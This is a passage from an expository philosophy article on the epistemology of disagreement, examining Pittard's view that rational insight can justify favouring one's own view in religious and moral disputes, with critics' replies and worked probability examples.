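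A fundamental disagreement can still call for some concession. Pittard describes Roger, whose starting credence in a claim is 0.99, and Fiona, who is equally sure of her own view. Learning how sure she is, but not which side she is on, gives Roger no reason to change his credence. He expects her to be right 90% of the time in these circumstances, so learning that she rejects the claim should lower his credence to about 0.917. The calculation is the same as for the diner who was right 99% of the time, but the diner's starting figure came from a track record that his friend accepted. If Fiona thinks equally well of Roger, her credence that he is wrong should also fall to about 0.917.

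A strong conciliationist will want them to concede more. Pittard considers a rule he calls fundamental calibration, which would require Roger to set his starting credence by the estimated reliability of someone who resembles him in ways that both sides accept. The rule has some appeal because exactly one of them is right, so a person chosen at random from the two would be right half the time. But Roger can conclude that he has an even chance of being right only if he has no further reason to think he is the one who is right. His starting credence would be such a reason if he were allowed to use it. Only something like Independence would forbid that, and Pittard argues that Independence loses its main support once instrumentalism has explained the easy cases.

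Christensen and others had already suggested that deep disagreements call for less concession, though Richard Feldman and Hilary Kornblith, among others, contest this. Christensen's reason concerns how wide a disagreement is, and Katia Vavova uses it to defend moral beliefs. Pittard's reason concerns where a disagreement comes from. Reading different newspapers may be enough to make two people disagree about dozens of moral questions, while a disagreement may be fundamental even if the two people agree about every other moral question.

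### Why some justification must be partisan

The argument that checking has to stop somewhere is also an argument that partisan justification exists. Suppose a credence were justified only if the person had neutral reasons for thinking herself reliable. The mother might then defend her musical judgment by pointing to her record at competitions. But she would have to trust her memory of that record and assume that the other judges were competent. These are further credences, so she would need neutral reasons for each, and then reasons for those. If she never reaches a credence that is justified without such support, none of her credences is justified. Most people think some of their credences are justified, so some justification must be partisan. Matheson accepts this conclusion, though he rejects much of what Pittard builds on the argument.

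Coherentists, who hold that beliefs support one another and that none comes first, could object to talk of starting points. Pittard admits that, on their view, a person might be able to examine any of her opinions from the standpoint of the others, so that no disagreement would count as fundamental. But even if coherentists are right, two people who kept treating themselves as instruments in this way might not arrive at the same credence.

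People can start from a neutral position by giving each possibility the same probability only if they agree on what the possibilities are. If the two possibilities are that the boy is the best violinist in the school and that he isn't, the probability that he is the best is one half. If there is instead one possibility for each of the school's twenty violinists, the probability is one in twenty. Choosing between these divisions is already a judgement of plausibility, and a critic could reject it.

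The argument most clearly protects beliefs that nearly everyone shares, such as the belief that memory is usually accurate. It does not follow that a disputed belief can have the same protection. Matheson summarises Pittard as concluding that people are justified in adopting the fundamental judgements they are inclined to adopt. If inclination were enough, the employer who distrusts his accountant because she is a woman could say that his low opinion of women in business was one of his fundamental judgements. Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to explain what makes some fundamental judgements justified and others not.

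### Accounts that protect both sides

One answer is that everyone may give special trust to her own intuitions. Ralph Wedgwood defended this view in 2010 against the argument that trusting oneself commits a person to trusting others. According to that argument, a person has to trust her own intuitions without proof that they are reliable, and because other people's intuitions come from much the same kind of mind, it would be arbitrary not to trust them as well.

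Wedgwood replies that people relate to their own intuitions differently than to other people's. Suppose two people hear about a doctor who lied to a dying patient to spare him distress. The lie seems wrong to one of them and kind to the other. The first can respond directly to her own sense that it was wrong, but she can respond to the second person's intuition only by forming a belief about what he feels and then asking whether his feelings are a good guide. Since the basic kind of trust consists in responding directly, she can't have that trust in his intuition.

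On this account, both of them may stand by their own intuitions to the same degree, and Wedgwood accepts this. Pittard accepts a constraint against favouring reasons because they are one's own, and Wedgwood's account conflicts with it. It is also doubtful that the difference Wedgwood describes can justify her in favouring her own intuition. It explains how each intuition reaches her, but once she knows about both, she still has to decide how strongly each one supports a conclusion about the doctor. Suppose she forgets the conversation and later finds both opinions in her diary. She now has only a report of each, so on Wedgwood's account neither is privileged. If she thinks the case through again and the old intuition returns, it becomes privileged again, although she has learned nothing new about whose intuitions are more accurate.

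Permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make different opinions rational, offers another way to defend both sides. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2014 that people can rationally have different standards for assessing evidence, and that a person may keep using her own after learning that someone else rationally uses different ones. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a case that tests this. He studied at Oxford, where most students came to believe that some sentences are true purely because of what their words mean. He noticed that most Harvard students of the time came to reject this, and that he probably would have too if he had gone there. If both groups reasoned well by reasonable standards, a permissivist can say that Cohen's discovery gives him no reason to think he reasoned badly.

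In *Epistemic Norms and Self-Defeat*, Matheson (2015) describes how this could work in a milder case. A woman believes compatibilism, the claim that people could have free will even if earlier events determined everything they do. She also justifiably believes that the evidence supports believing it and suspending judgement equally well. Meeting someone who disagrees gives her a reason to stop believing, but her belief about the evidence completely defeats that reason. She needs to be justified in thinking that the evidence is permissive in this way, even if it is.

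Permissivism protects both sides, since each can admit that the other is rational, but it is hard to explain why either should then remain confident. If Cohen thinks the Harvard students' standards are as reasonable as his own, he seems to have no better claim to the truth than they have. White asks why someone who accepts this shouldn't choose a belief by taking a pill that produces one at random. Schoenfield can answer that Cohen's standards, judged by those same standards, are more likely to lead to the truth, and that a pill might leave him with a belief they don't support. But the Harvard students can say the same about their standards. This may be a good enough reason not to call either side irrational, but it gives Cohen only a weak reason to feel sure that he is right.

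Lackey relies on a more ordinary fact, that people usually know more about their own condition than about anyone else's. This was part of her explanation of the diner who repeatedly checked his sum on a calculator, and it works even better in another of her cases, in which three longtime housemates are having dinner together. One asks the second to pass the wine to the third, and he replies that the third isn't there. The woman who asked can see the third housemate across the table. She knows that she isn't joking, and she has no sign that she is ill or has taken anything, but she can't be nearly so sure of these things about him.

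If he is sincere, he can say the same about himself. Lackey's account therefore gives both of them the same kind of reason, though its strength may differ if one of them has been behaving oddly all evening. She also holds that how much a person should concede depends on how well justified her initial confidence was, so the account can favour one side. But knowing that one isn't joking is useful only when joking, lying and illness are more likely explanations of the disagreement than an honest mistake. They rarely are in philosophy, religion and music. The violinist's mother, for example, has no reason to suspect that her friend is drunk. And as Christensen argued about the calculator case, this kind of reason is independent of the dispute, so it can't show how a partisan reason would work.

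### Accounts that favour whoever is right

Wedgwood and Schoenfield struggle to explain why the colonist who found slavery abhorrent was better placed than her neighbours. On Plantinga's theory, she was better placed if her moral sense was working properly and theirs was not. He holds that a belief has warrant, the quality that turns true belief into knowledge, when it comes from faculties that are working properly, in an environment that suits them, according to a design that reliably aims at truth. The believer doesn't have to be able to show that these conditions are met. Plantinga argues that if God exists, people may well have such a faculty that gives them knowledge of him.

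One of Plantinga's best-known examples concerns an interested party. An academic has a motive and an opportunity to steal an embarrassing letter from his chairman's office, and he has done such things before. A trustworthy colleague reports seeing him slip into the office at about the right time. In fact he spent the whole afternoon walking alone in the woods, and he remembers it clearly. His colleagues have good reason to think him guilty, but he seems entitled to believe that he is innocent, even though he has a lot to lose if they are right. Plantinga says that the academic's memory gives this belief enough warrant to defeat the evidence against it on its own.

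Most people will agree about the letter, but it isn't clear that proper function explains why. The accused man's memory could explain it instead, since his colleagues lack that memory, just as Christensen had a memory of his bacon and eggs. To test the theory, suppose that a second man did steal the letter, and that shame has given him an equally vivid memory of walking in the woods. On Plantinga's theory, the innocent man's belief has warrant and the thief's has none, but neither man can use the theory to find out whether he is the innocent one. The theory also violates a constraint Pittard accepts, that a person must be able to discern her reason for trusting herself.

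Kelly's early view, from 2005, favours whoever has judged the evidence correctly. He argued that when two peers reach opposite conclusions, one's belief in a claim and the other's rejection of it are equally strong evidence on opposite sides. They cancel out, leaving the original evidence to settle what both should believe. Right, who adopted a credence of 0.2 because the evidence supported it, may therefore stay at 0.2, and Wrong should move from 0.8 to 0.2. Kelly also thought it strange that actual disagreement should matter so much, when it can depend on an accident such as whether a tyrant has killed all the likely dissenters. Their deaths would not make the arguments they would have given any better or worse.

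The cancelling looks much like what happened at the races, where the two verdicts cancelled and left the probability from before the race. But the man and his friend agreed on that probability, while Right and Wrong disagree about what the original evidence supports. Neither can look up the answer, and each thinks the evidence supports his or her own figure. If they both try to follow Kelly's advice, Right will stay at 0.2 and Wrong at 0.8.

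In 2010 Kelly moved to the total evidence view. The opinions of peers now count alongside the original evidence, so Right should move part of the way towards 0.5. Because Right and Wrong have the same total evidence, they should end up at the same credence, and Wrong has to move further to reach it. The opinions of many independent peers can outweigh almost everything else. This view agrees better with ordinary judgement than the earlier one did, and it keeps an advantage for the person who reasoned well, although it does not help her recognise that she is that person.

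The same difficulty affects an argument about accuracy. Critics of weak conciliationism object that people would be more accurate if they always gave a peer's view equal weight. Pittard measures inaccuracy by the square of the distance between a person's credence in a claim and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0, so that lower scores are better. Someone who stays at 0.5 always scores 0.25. Suppose instead that people reason correctly and then give their conclusion a credence of 0.7. They score 0.09 if the conclusion is true and 0.49 if it is false. If correct reasoning leads to the truth with probability *r*, then:

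expected inaccuracy = 0.09*r* + 0.49(1 − *r*) = 0.49 − 0.4*r*

This is lower than 0.25 whenever *r* is above 0.6. So if correct reasoning leads to the truth more than 60% of the time, people who reason correctly and then favour their own conclusions do better than people who split the difference.

However, when two peers disagree and each gives 0.7 to their own side, the one who is right scores 0.09 and the other scores 0.49. Their average is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 each would score by giving 0.5. Favouring whatever conclusion seems correct to you is therefore a bad policy, at least between equals, even though reasoning correctly and then favouring your conclusion is a good one. Someone in the middle of a dispute may be unable to tell which policy she is following.

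### Whether the justification survives a challenge

Matheson's main objection to Pittard's use of the regress argument is that a person who has partisan justification may lose it when somebody disagrees with her. A sceptic about the external world points out that people could be dreaming, but offers no reason to think they are. Partisan justification may be a good answer to him, because he has asked only what entitles people to rely on their senses in the first place. A peer's disagreement, however, is a reason to think that a mistake has actually occurred, and nothing neutral suggests that the mistake was the peer's. The fact that people can be justified without neutral reasons before anyone challenges them does not show that they can meet a challenge without them.

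Matheson adds that Pittard makes this point against theories like Plantinga's. Pittard accepts that well-designed faculties might produce rational religious beliefs, but holds that a believer who then meets a defeater needs something more. Matheson sees no reason why partisan justification should be different.

According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his work, he holds that disagreement with a peer undercuts a person's justification, however strong that justification is. Matheson, in *Disagreement Skepticism and the Rationality of Religious Belief*, argues that on the equal weight view, the present state of religious disagreement gives people a defeater for both belief and disbelief in God.

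The innocent man in Plantinga's story is justified in trusting his memory despite very strong evidence against him. His case is not a counterexample, because his colleagues were not in the woods and so are not his peers on the question of where he was. The violinist's mother has no such advantage over a friend who heard the same concerts.

Matheson allows that one defeater can defeat another, as in his example of the woman who believed compatibilism. The remaining question is whether partisan justification can ever defeat a defeater. Pittard calls Matheson's objections important in his reply to the review, *The Epistemic Challenge of Religious Disagreement*, published later in 2020. One answer can be drawn from his 2019 paper. Roger gives full weight to Fiona's dissent, as the opinion of someone who is right nine times in ten, and his credence falls from 0.99 to 0.917. On this view he has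 met the challenge, and he remains confident because he had good reason to be very confident beforehand.

This answer works if Fiona's dissent is evidence only about the claim. Matheson could say that it is also evidence about Roger's starting credence, which the calculation assumes. Suppose Roger learns that somebody has given him a drug that makes people find arbitrary claims obvious. He should stop trusting his starting credence of 0.99, rather than use it to conclude that the claim is probably one of the true ones. So there can be reason to stop trusting a starting credence even if there is no earlier one from which to assess it.

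Fiona's dissent is weaker evidence than news of the drug, since her starting point might be the faulty one. But if Roger can find no difference between his own conviction and one that a drug could have given him, it is hard to see why he should trust his conviction over hers. The regress argument can't supply that difference, because it applies to both of them. Pittard himself proposes that Roger may have a rational insight that Fiona lacks.

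## Rational insight as a reason to favour one's own view

More than twenty years before Pittard's book, van Inwagen (1996) made the same kind of suggestion about himself in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?*, while wondering how he could justifiably disagree with the philosopher David Lewis.

### An insight that its owner cannot pass on

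Van Inwagen believed that free will is incompatible with determinism, that unrealized possibilities are not physical objects, and that human beings do not extend through time as they extend through space. Lewis, whose ability van Inwagen thought formidable, rejected all three claims, even though he knew and understood every argument van Inwagen could give for them. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some philosophical insight into these questions that Lewis lacked. The insight would have to be incommunicable, because van Inwagen had done all he could to communicate it and Lewis still disagreed.

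Peter van Inwagen suggested that he had a philosophical insight that David Lewis lacked, but he offered this only as a guess. He was confident only that there must be some good explanation of how he could be justified. His first reason was that his beliefs seemed to him undeniably true, and his second was that he did not want to end up unable to accept any philosophical claim of consequence. The second reason is a wish, which is no evidence that he had an insight. The first doesn't favour him over Lewis, because Lewis's beliefs presumably seemed just as true to Lewis, who could have made the same guess about himself.

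Van Inwagen used this guess in discussing W. K. Clifford's rule, often quoted by critics of religion, that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. If evidence includes only what people can publish or show to a court, along with what they have sensed and remember, it doesn't adequately support most opinions in philosophy and politics; otherwise well-informed people would agree about them far more than they do. If evidence also includes insight, some of those opinions may be justified, but then nobody can rule out that some religious believers have a justifying insight too.

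Van Inwagen also doubted that anyone who thinks philosophical beliefs can be justified would say that the sharply opposed beliefs of Rudolf Carnap and Martin Heidegger were both justified. He was therefore looking for something that favours only one side of a dispute, unlike Wedgwood's special trust in one's own intuitions, which favours each side from its own point of view.

### Just seeing that an answer is wrong

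Some examples of rational insight are much simpler than the dispute about free will. Christensen imagines that the man who worked out a share of $43 hears his friend announce $450. Five shares of $43 come to $215, so her figure for one share is larger than the whole bill. Almost everyone thinks he can ignore her answer. Yet he and his friend are normally equally good at these sums, so the equal weight view seems to require him to take her answer as seriously as his own.

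Christensen's explanation is that the man has checked his answer against common sense, which is more reliable than mental arithmetic, and has no reason to think that she did the same. Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, replies that the man could still ignore her answer even if he learned that she did check.

Suppose that, as in the $280 example, she found his answer just as absurd and each of them had been right in half of such disputes. Elga would then give the man no advantage. Bogardus finds that deeply implausible, because $450 is obviously wrong whatever their record. Bogardus seems right about an ordinary diner. But in half of these disputes, a man with the record Elga describes would have given the wrong answer and found the right one absurd, so it is less clear that he should trust what seems obvious to him now.

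Bogardus explains the case by distinguishing between knowledge from reports and knowledge from direct acquaintance. Someone who reads a thermometer learns the temperature from a report, and someone who works out a share of a bill in his head similarly relies on reports from memory and other faculties. But nobody needs a report to know that one share can't be larger than the whole bill. People just see it, as they see that two and two make four.

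The man can then reason that if his friend doesn't see that a share of $450 is impossible, he has evidence that she lacks. If she does see it, either she doesn't believe her answer, perhaps because she is joking, or she believes something that she can see is false, and her mind isn't working properly. In each case, they are not peers who disagree about the same evidence, so the equal weight view doesn't apply. Bogardus therefore offers his explanation as a defence of that view.

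He has a stranger example in which the two people certainly use the same method. A neuroscientist connects their brains so that they feel the same bodily sensations and are equally good at describing them. If one notices a faint sensation that could be a pain or an itch, and the other denies that it is a pain, she should give the denial as much weight as her own impression. But if she feels as though she has stepped in a bear trap, she needn't give the denial equal weight.

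Bogardus's reasoning probably does not respect Independence, although he thinks it does. The man starts from the fact that a share of $450 is impossible, and his friend's answer implies that it isn't. A diner who says that his friend must be wrong because the share is $43 also starts from something she denies. The main difference is that the first man can see that his starting point is true.

Bogardus and Burton explain that Pittard's Bayesian account of the restaurant bill supports the same conclusion about the $450 case without relying on Independence. A friend who says $450 has made a mistake whatever the true share is, and she is about as likely to make it if the diner's answer of $43 is right as if he has made some smaller mistake of his own. The likelihood ratio is therefore about one to one, so if he was 90% confident in $43 before she spoke, he can stay at about 90%.

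Bogardus later applied the idea to religion in *Disagreeing with the (religious) skeptic* (2012). The ontological argument is meant to prove that God exists from the concept of God alone. If it is sound, someone who follows it might just see that God exists, but if the concept of God is incoherent, an atheist might just see that instead. Bogardus has also met people who told him that all is one, and that they were therefore identical with him and with the number 38. He thinks people can just see that this is false.

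Bogardus goes further with an example in which two people watch a horse race, and one says that there was no race because the universe began a moment ago with a false appearance of age. The other can't just see that this is false, but she can just see that it is an unreasonable conclusion to draw from their evidence, so she may stop treating her companion as a peer. Bogardus thinks that some religious believers may respond to atheists in the same way, because God's existence seems as obvious to them as the reality of the past. He has met such believers in the American Midwest and South, and atheists in Scandinavia who find atheism just as obvious. He concludes that religious disputes rarely call for equal weight, although he has conceded ground to friends who disagreed with him about whether evil is a good objection to belief in God.

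The Midwestern believers and the Scandinavian atheists can't both be seeing the truth, so Bogardus has moved here from what people see to what strikes them as obvious. If that were enough to justify dismissing those who disagree, the employer who distrusts his accountant because she is a woman could dismiss her too, as long as his low opinion of women in business struck him as obvious enough.

### What Pittard means by insight

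Pittard also holds that seeing the truth matters, but he doesn't require the truth to be as plain as in the $450 case. He calls his position rationalist weak conciliationism, and the rationalist part sets the condition for favouring one's own view. Lougheed (2020), in *John Pittard, Disagreement, Deference, and Religious Commitment*, quotes him as saying that confident religious belief is probably justified only to the extent that the believer's insight justifies her in thinking her outlook rationally stronger than her critics'. If she grants that theirs is just as rational, she can't have partisan justification. Pittard therefore can't use the permissivist's defence of Cohen, on which Cohen could admit that the Harvard students were as rational as he was.

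According to Pittard, people can have insight into the truth of a claim, its probability, or the soundness of an argument for it. Benton reports that "insight" is a success term, meaning it applies only when a person really has grasped something, just as a person can "remember" a party only if it took place. Someone whose thinking is thoroughly confused has no insight, however sure he is that he does.

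A belief supported by insight can still be false. Suppose Sierra, the student who solved the Monty Hall problem, plays the game herself. She switches doors because she sees that switching wins two times in three, and she believes that the car is behind her new door. One time in three her belief will be false, even though it rests on a real insight into the odds.

Pittard says that a person may also have a real insight into the truth of one claim but mistake that claim for a very similar one. Arjun, the student who thinks that switching brings no advantage, may have done this. If the host had opened one of the other doors at random and happened not to reveal the car, switching would bring no advantage. Arjun may see this clearly but fail to notice that the host in the puzzle knows where the car is.

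Pittard thinks that perfectly clear insight is rare, and some people have insights they can't put into words. This makes van Inwagen's guess about himself easier to accept, because an insight that is hard to express is also hard to pass on. The insight would still not give van Inwagen a reason that only he could have. Lewis would have had the same reason to change his mind if he had come to see the same thing.

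Pittard can use the requirement of insight to explain what makes some fundamental judgements justified and others not, a question the regress argument left open. The colonist who found slavery abhorrent could see that it was wrong. The employer may be just as strongly inclined to think that women are bad at business, but he cannot see that this is true, because it is false. Christensen's weaker principle alone could not distinguish between these two cases.

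Some philosophers find insight mysterious, because the facts that make a mathematical or moral claim true do not seem to act on anyone's brain. Pittard grants that it is mysterious but replies that philosophers lack illuminating accounts of many mental states that everyone accepts. Bogardus and Burton think the difficulty is worse, because if insight is a process in the brain, it is a series of causes and effects, and any such series can go wrong. Insight therefore seems unable to give people direct and certain access to a truth. This objection is more serious for Bogardus's earlier account of just seeing than for Pittard's account, which already allows that people can be mistaken about their insights.

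### What Sierra can see

Sierra argues that switching wins two times in three. The car is equally likely to have been placed behind each of the three doors. Suppose the contestant picks door 1. If the car is behind door 1, switching loses. If it is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, and switching wins. If it is behind door 3, he has to open door 2, and switching wins again. Arjun argues that the car is equally likely to be behind either of the two doors that remain closed.

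If the students considered only their equally good records, they should move to about the same credence in Sierra's answer. Pittard thinks Sierra may stay more confident than that, because she has compared the two arguments and can see that hers is sound, even though she can't say exactly where Arjun's goes wrong.

An opponent will question how reliable this comparison is. Pope's review, also titled *John Pittard, Disagreement, Deference, and Religious Commitment*, explains Pittard's reply. Suppose Sierra knows that when she and Arjun disagree and she sides with whichever answer seems more rational to her, she is right half the time. If she knew nothing else about how she reached her view, she should be no more confident in her answer than in his. But she can also describe what she did more narrowly, as accepting this particular argument after following its steps. She reasoned very differently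 in many of her past disputes with Arjun, so she needn't judge the argument by how often she was right in them.

However, Sierra has no separate record for the narrower process. She thinks it is reliable because she can see that each step is sound, and Christensen would tell her to set that reason aside because Arjun disputes it. The example therefore can't prove to someone who accepts Independence that the rule is wrong. It can only make the rule look unattractive, which it does fairly well, since it seems odd for Sierra to be as unsure about her three cases as about a coin toss.

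But readers who know the puzzle know that she is right, so her confidence may seem reasonable partly because they share it. She and Arjun could also play the game with cups a few hundred times and count the wins, which would give both of them a reason, independent of their dispute, to accept her answer. To judge the case fairly, readers would have to imagine meeting both arguments for the first time, with no cups to test them, and finding one more convincing.

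Sierra still has her argument in mind, whereas the diner no longer does and the man at the races never had one. Pittard therefore requires the two men, but not Sierra, to give the other person's opinion equal weight.

### How emotion might help someone see

Few religious believers have anything like Sierra's argument, so it is harder to say what an insight into a religion would be. Pittard argues that emotional experiences can make such insights possible, a view he calls affective rationalism. As Pope sets out the reasoning, whatever grounds most people have for or against a religion involve values, so any insight they have into it probably comes through moral, aesthetic or other evaluative judgements. A person may need to feel something before she can make those judgements well.

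For example, someone may know that parents make large sacrifices for their children without seeing why the sacrifices are worth making. She may see why when she has a child of her own. She might then also see that love can be worth a great deal of suffering, and the suffering in the world might seem a weaker objection to the existence of a good God. Pittard also allows that an experience of loneliness or suffering may help someone see the merits of atheism.

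He still counts these insights as a priori, meaning that their justification doesn't come from the senses. An emotional experience may enable a person to see something without being her evidence for it. Similarly, only someone who has seen colours fully understands the claim that nothing can be red and green all over, but she doesn't have to inspect objects to find out that it is true.

Benton notes that this lets Pittard's account apply to people who know no philosophy, since they can have an insight without being able to state an argument. Pittard also differs from Plantinga, whose theory doesn't require a believer to see anything in her belief's favour. Pittard thinks such a believer still needs insight once equally qualified people disagree with her.

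Emotions also distort judgement. Pittard accepts that emotional bias is common in religion, but he denies that this removes the justification a person gets from a genuine insight. Pope would like a clearer account of which emotions help and which get in the way. Lougheed has a related worry that Pittard is willing to trust ways of forming beliefs that are neither universal nor unavoidable. A large dose of a hallucinogenic drug will give someone many new beliefs, and Lougheed complains that Pittard never says where to draw the line. Pittard can answer that what the drug produces is mostly not insight, since "insight" is a success term. This is true, but it won't help the person who has taken the drug to tell which of their new beliefs are insights.

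We need to draw such a line for the violinist's mother too. Someone who has never been moved by music may be unable to judge how well a slow movement was played, so the mother's feelings may help her notice something real. But she loves her son and may be moved because he is the one playing. Even if her feelings help, they can give her insight only into how much his expression makes up for any missed notes, not into whether he missed any.

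### Mary and the five religions

Pittard uses a numerical example, which Bogardus and Burton set out in full, to show how much confidence insight can preserve. Mary lives in a world with only five religious outlooks, no two of which can both be true. She has a moderately clear insight into considerations that strongly favour her own. She knows that she may be wrong about having this insight, or may overestimate how strongly it supports her religion. Before she learns what anyone else believes, her credence in her religion is 0.8, which Pittard stipulates is rational.

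She then learns that either almost everyone shares her view or opinion divides evenly among the five. She gives a probability of 0.7 to a consensus in favour of her religion, 0.2 to disagreement in which one group has genuine insight, and 0.1 to disagreement in which no group does.

If there is a consensus, she has neutral support as well as her insight, so she gives her religion 90% of the 0.7. If people disagree and nobody has insight, she has no reason to favour her own group, so she gives her religion only 20% of the 0.1. In the middle column, she uses her insight as a symmetry breaker, a reason to think one side of an otherwise even dispute is better placed. Because her insight is moderately clear, she thinks her group is probably the one that has it, and she gives her religion 80% of the 0.2.

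| | Consensus for her religion | Disagreement, one group has insight | Disagreement, no group has insight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her religion is true | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Her religion is false | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Now she learns that people disagree. She removes the consensus column and divides the remaining figures by 0.3 so that they add up to 1. Her credence in her religion becomes (0.16 + 0.02) / 0.3 = 0.6, down from 0.81.

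A strong conciliationist would have her treat the five religions equally in the middle column too. Her religion would then get 0.04 there instead of 0.16, and her credence would be (0.04 + 0.02) / 0.3 = 0.2. Pittard (2023), in *Précis of Disagreement, Deference, and Religious Commitment*, argues that people who accept this kind of impartiality become so uncertain about values that they arguably can't rationally pursue either a religious or an explicitly irreligious way of life. Like van Inwagen's dislike of scepticism, this is a good reason to hope that impartiality is mistaken, but little evidence that it is.

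The difference between 0.6 and 0.2 depends heavily on how Mary divides the 0.3 between the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose her insight is just as clear, but she gives only 0.05 to disagreement in which one group has insight and 0.25 to disagreement in which no group does. Her religion gets four fifths of the 0.05, which is 0.04, and a fifth of the 0.25, which is 0.05. When she learns that people disagree, her credence in her religion falls to 0.09 / 0.3 = 0.3, so she should think it is probably false.

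If *q* is the probability that some group has insight, given that people disagree, her final credence is:

0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*

In Pittard's version *q* is two thirds, and in the less hopeful version it is one sixth. Mary can still think her religion more likely true than false only if *q* is above one half. If her insight were less clear, so that she gave her religion only half of the middle column, her credence would be 0.4 even with Pittard's figures. Bogardus and Burton show that any partiality in that column will leave her more confident than strict impartiality would, though perhaps only slightly.

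Most of her protection therefore comes from assuming both that somebody probably has religious insight and that her own group probably has it. Her insight into the merits of her religion most obviously supports the second assumption. Pittard says that no general principle fixes the figures for the first, and that they depend on what Mary thinks of people's cognitive capacities, especially in religion. The even split should itself make her more doubtful of the first assumption, because such a split is more surprising if one group has insight than if none does. An atheist who thinks nobody has any capacity for religious insight would put *q* near zero, and Mary would need a reason to reject that estimate.

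Pittard could reply that Mary's insight also supports the first assumption, since if she really sees that her religion has the stronger case, at least one group has insight. This is reasonable, but it makes both assumptions rest on the same experience. A member of any of the other four religions who is equally impressed by what he seems to see can use Mary's figures to fill in the table for his own religion. If everyone does this, they will all end up 60% confident, and at least four fifths of them will be wrong. Pittard would say that those who lack insight are not entitled to the figures they started with, but they may not know that they lack it.

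## Can real insight be told from the feeling of insight?

Pittard holds that Sierra may stay confident about the Monty Hall problem because she sees that her argument is sound. But Arjun, who is wrong, might feel just as strongly that he sees that his own argument is sound. Benton points out that Pittard does not consider this possibility, and argues that it leaves Pittard with a dilemma.

If Arjun's conviction counts as an insight, it justifies him as much as Sierra's justifies her, and both may keep their beliefs despite the disagreement. Pittard's view would then hardly be conciliatory, and would protect both sides of a dispute much as Wedgwood's does. If Arjun's conviction doesn't count, only Sierra is justified, even though everything seems to Arjun as it would if he had an insight. His justification would then depend on something he can't check. Benton thinks Pittard has little sympathy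 for theories that separate justification from the thinker's own point of view in this way.

Pittard has to accept the second option, because he uses "insight" only where a person really has grasped something. But he can deny that the two students are in equal positions. Sierra may be able to tell that she has an insight even though Arjun can't tell that he lacks one. Similarly, a person buttering toast can tell that she is awake, even though a person dreaming about breakfast usually can't tell that she is asleep. According to Pope, an important part of Pittard's defence is that direct awareness gives a person an advantage without making her infallible.

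Bogardus and Burton discuss an extreme example from Pittard, in which a devious neuroscientist makes someone see only blackness while confidently believing that she sees many colours. Pittard denies that such errors about one's own experience would show that nobody is ever directly aware of their experience. Bogardus and Burton doubt the example, because they think she would soon notice the blackness and give up the belief. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences accurately unless they are distracted or irrational. But they grant that Pittard needs only milder errors, such as those people make when they aren't paying attention, and that these surely occur.

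This gives Pittard a reasonable answer to Benton about who is justified, since Sierra has a reason that she can discern and Arjun merely thinks he has one. The answer is less helpful as advice, because if both students try to follow the rule "stay confident if you have an insight", both will stay confident, just as Right and Wrong both kept their credences when they tried to follow Kelly's early view.

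### A reason to think the insight is one's own

Matheson doubts that even Sierra is well placed, because he thinks a person in a dispute needs an undefeated reason to believe that she has the real insight and her opponent does not. Unless she can discern that she has it, appealing to that fact would violate the internal reason constraint, which Pittard accepts. Matheson's objection is not that people sometimes mistake a false insight for a real one, since a fallible source can still justify beliefs.

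Matheson compares insight with memory. An accurate memory has features a person can notice, but its accuracy need not be one of them. The academic whose colleagues suspect him of stealing a letter can describe his walk in the woods, but so can a thief whose shame has given him a false memory of such a walk. Likewise, Sierra can notice how compelling her argument seems without being able to notice that her impression is a real insight.

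The comparison with being awake doesn't fully answer this. The woman buttering toast has no particular reason to think she is dreaming. She would have one if she learned that either she or her sister had been given a drug that causes vivid dreams about breakfast. Sierra's position is more like that second case, because she knows that either she or Arjun is wrong. The detective who stayed up all night may have had a real insight into the file, but most epistemologists think she should still doubt her conclusion after hearing the lieutenant's news.

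However, evidence can weaken a reason without removing it. The lieutenant tells the detective that she has reasoned badly after every sleepless night, whereas Arjun's disagreement shows only that one of two equally good students has made a mistake. Sierra might therefore become less confident but still think she is probably right. Whether that is justified depends on what she has in her favour besides a feeling of insight.

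A calculation can show how much the feeling of insight contributes. Suppose that two people disagree and exactly one of them has a real insight. Before considering how their insights feel, each thinks they are equally likely to have the real one. Real insights feel very clear 60% of the time and illusory ones 10% of the time, and the rest feel faint. One of the two people finds that her own insight feels very clear.

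| What she knows about his feeling | Chance of these feelings if she has the insight | Chance of these feelings if he has it | Probability that she has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| It is faint | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.93 |
| It is very clear | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.50 |

Her feeling is good evidence until she learns that his is just as clear, and then the two cancel out. A bystander who knew how both people felt could make the same calculation without taking a side, so her feeling gives her only a neutral reason. If she is entitled to a probability above one half in the last row, something other than the feeling must justify it.

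Sierra also has the argument itself. If someone asks why she thinks Arjun is wrong, she can say that when the car is behind door 2 and the contestant has picked door 1, the host has to open door 3. She doesn't have to mention having an insight. She can discern this reason, so relying on it doesn't violate the internal reason constraint. Matheson could reply that she may not use the argument because Arjun disputes it, but that reply would rely on something like Independence, which Pittard rejects.

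Matheson's objection is harder to answer when a person can't put her insight into words. This may often be true of the insights that Pittard thinks emotional experiences make possible. Such a person can say little more than that her view seems right to her, and her opponent can say the same about his.

Matheson also objects that insight doesn't divide cases the way Pittard wants, with large concessions in superficial disagreements and smaller ones in fundamental disagreements. A diner may have real insight into a sum, and two people with different starting points may both lack insight. Pittard can accept the second possibility, since he holds that a fundamental judgement has partisan justification only if insight supports it. The diner's insight is a bigger problem for him, and Bogardus and Burton develop that part of the objection in more detail.

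### Eyesight at the races

In 2023 the *International Journal for the Study of Skepticism* published a symposium on Pittard's book, with his replies. In their paper for the symposium, Bogardus and Burton ask why a moderately clear insight should count for more than a clear view of something.

In Elga's horse race, a man sees Horse A win, and his friend Beth reports that Horse B won. Suppose that the light was good, he was thinking clearly, and A really did win. Pittard agrees that the man should still give Beth's report as much weight as his own view if her eyesight is as good as his, because having seen correctly does not entitle him to favour his own eyes.

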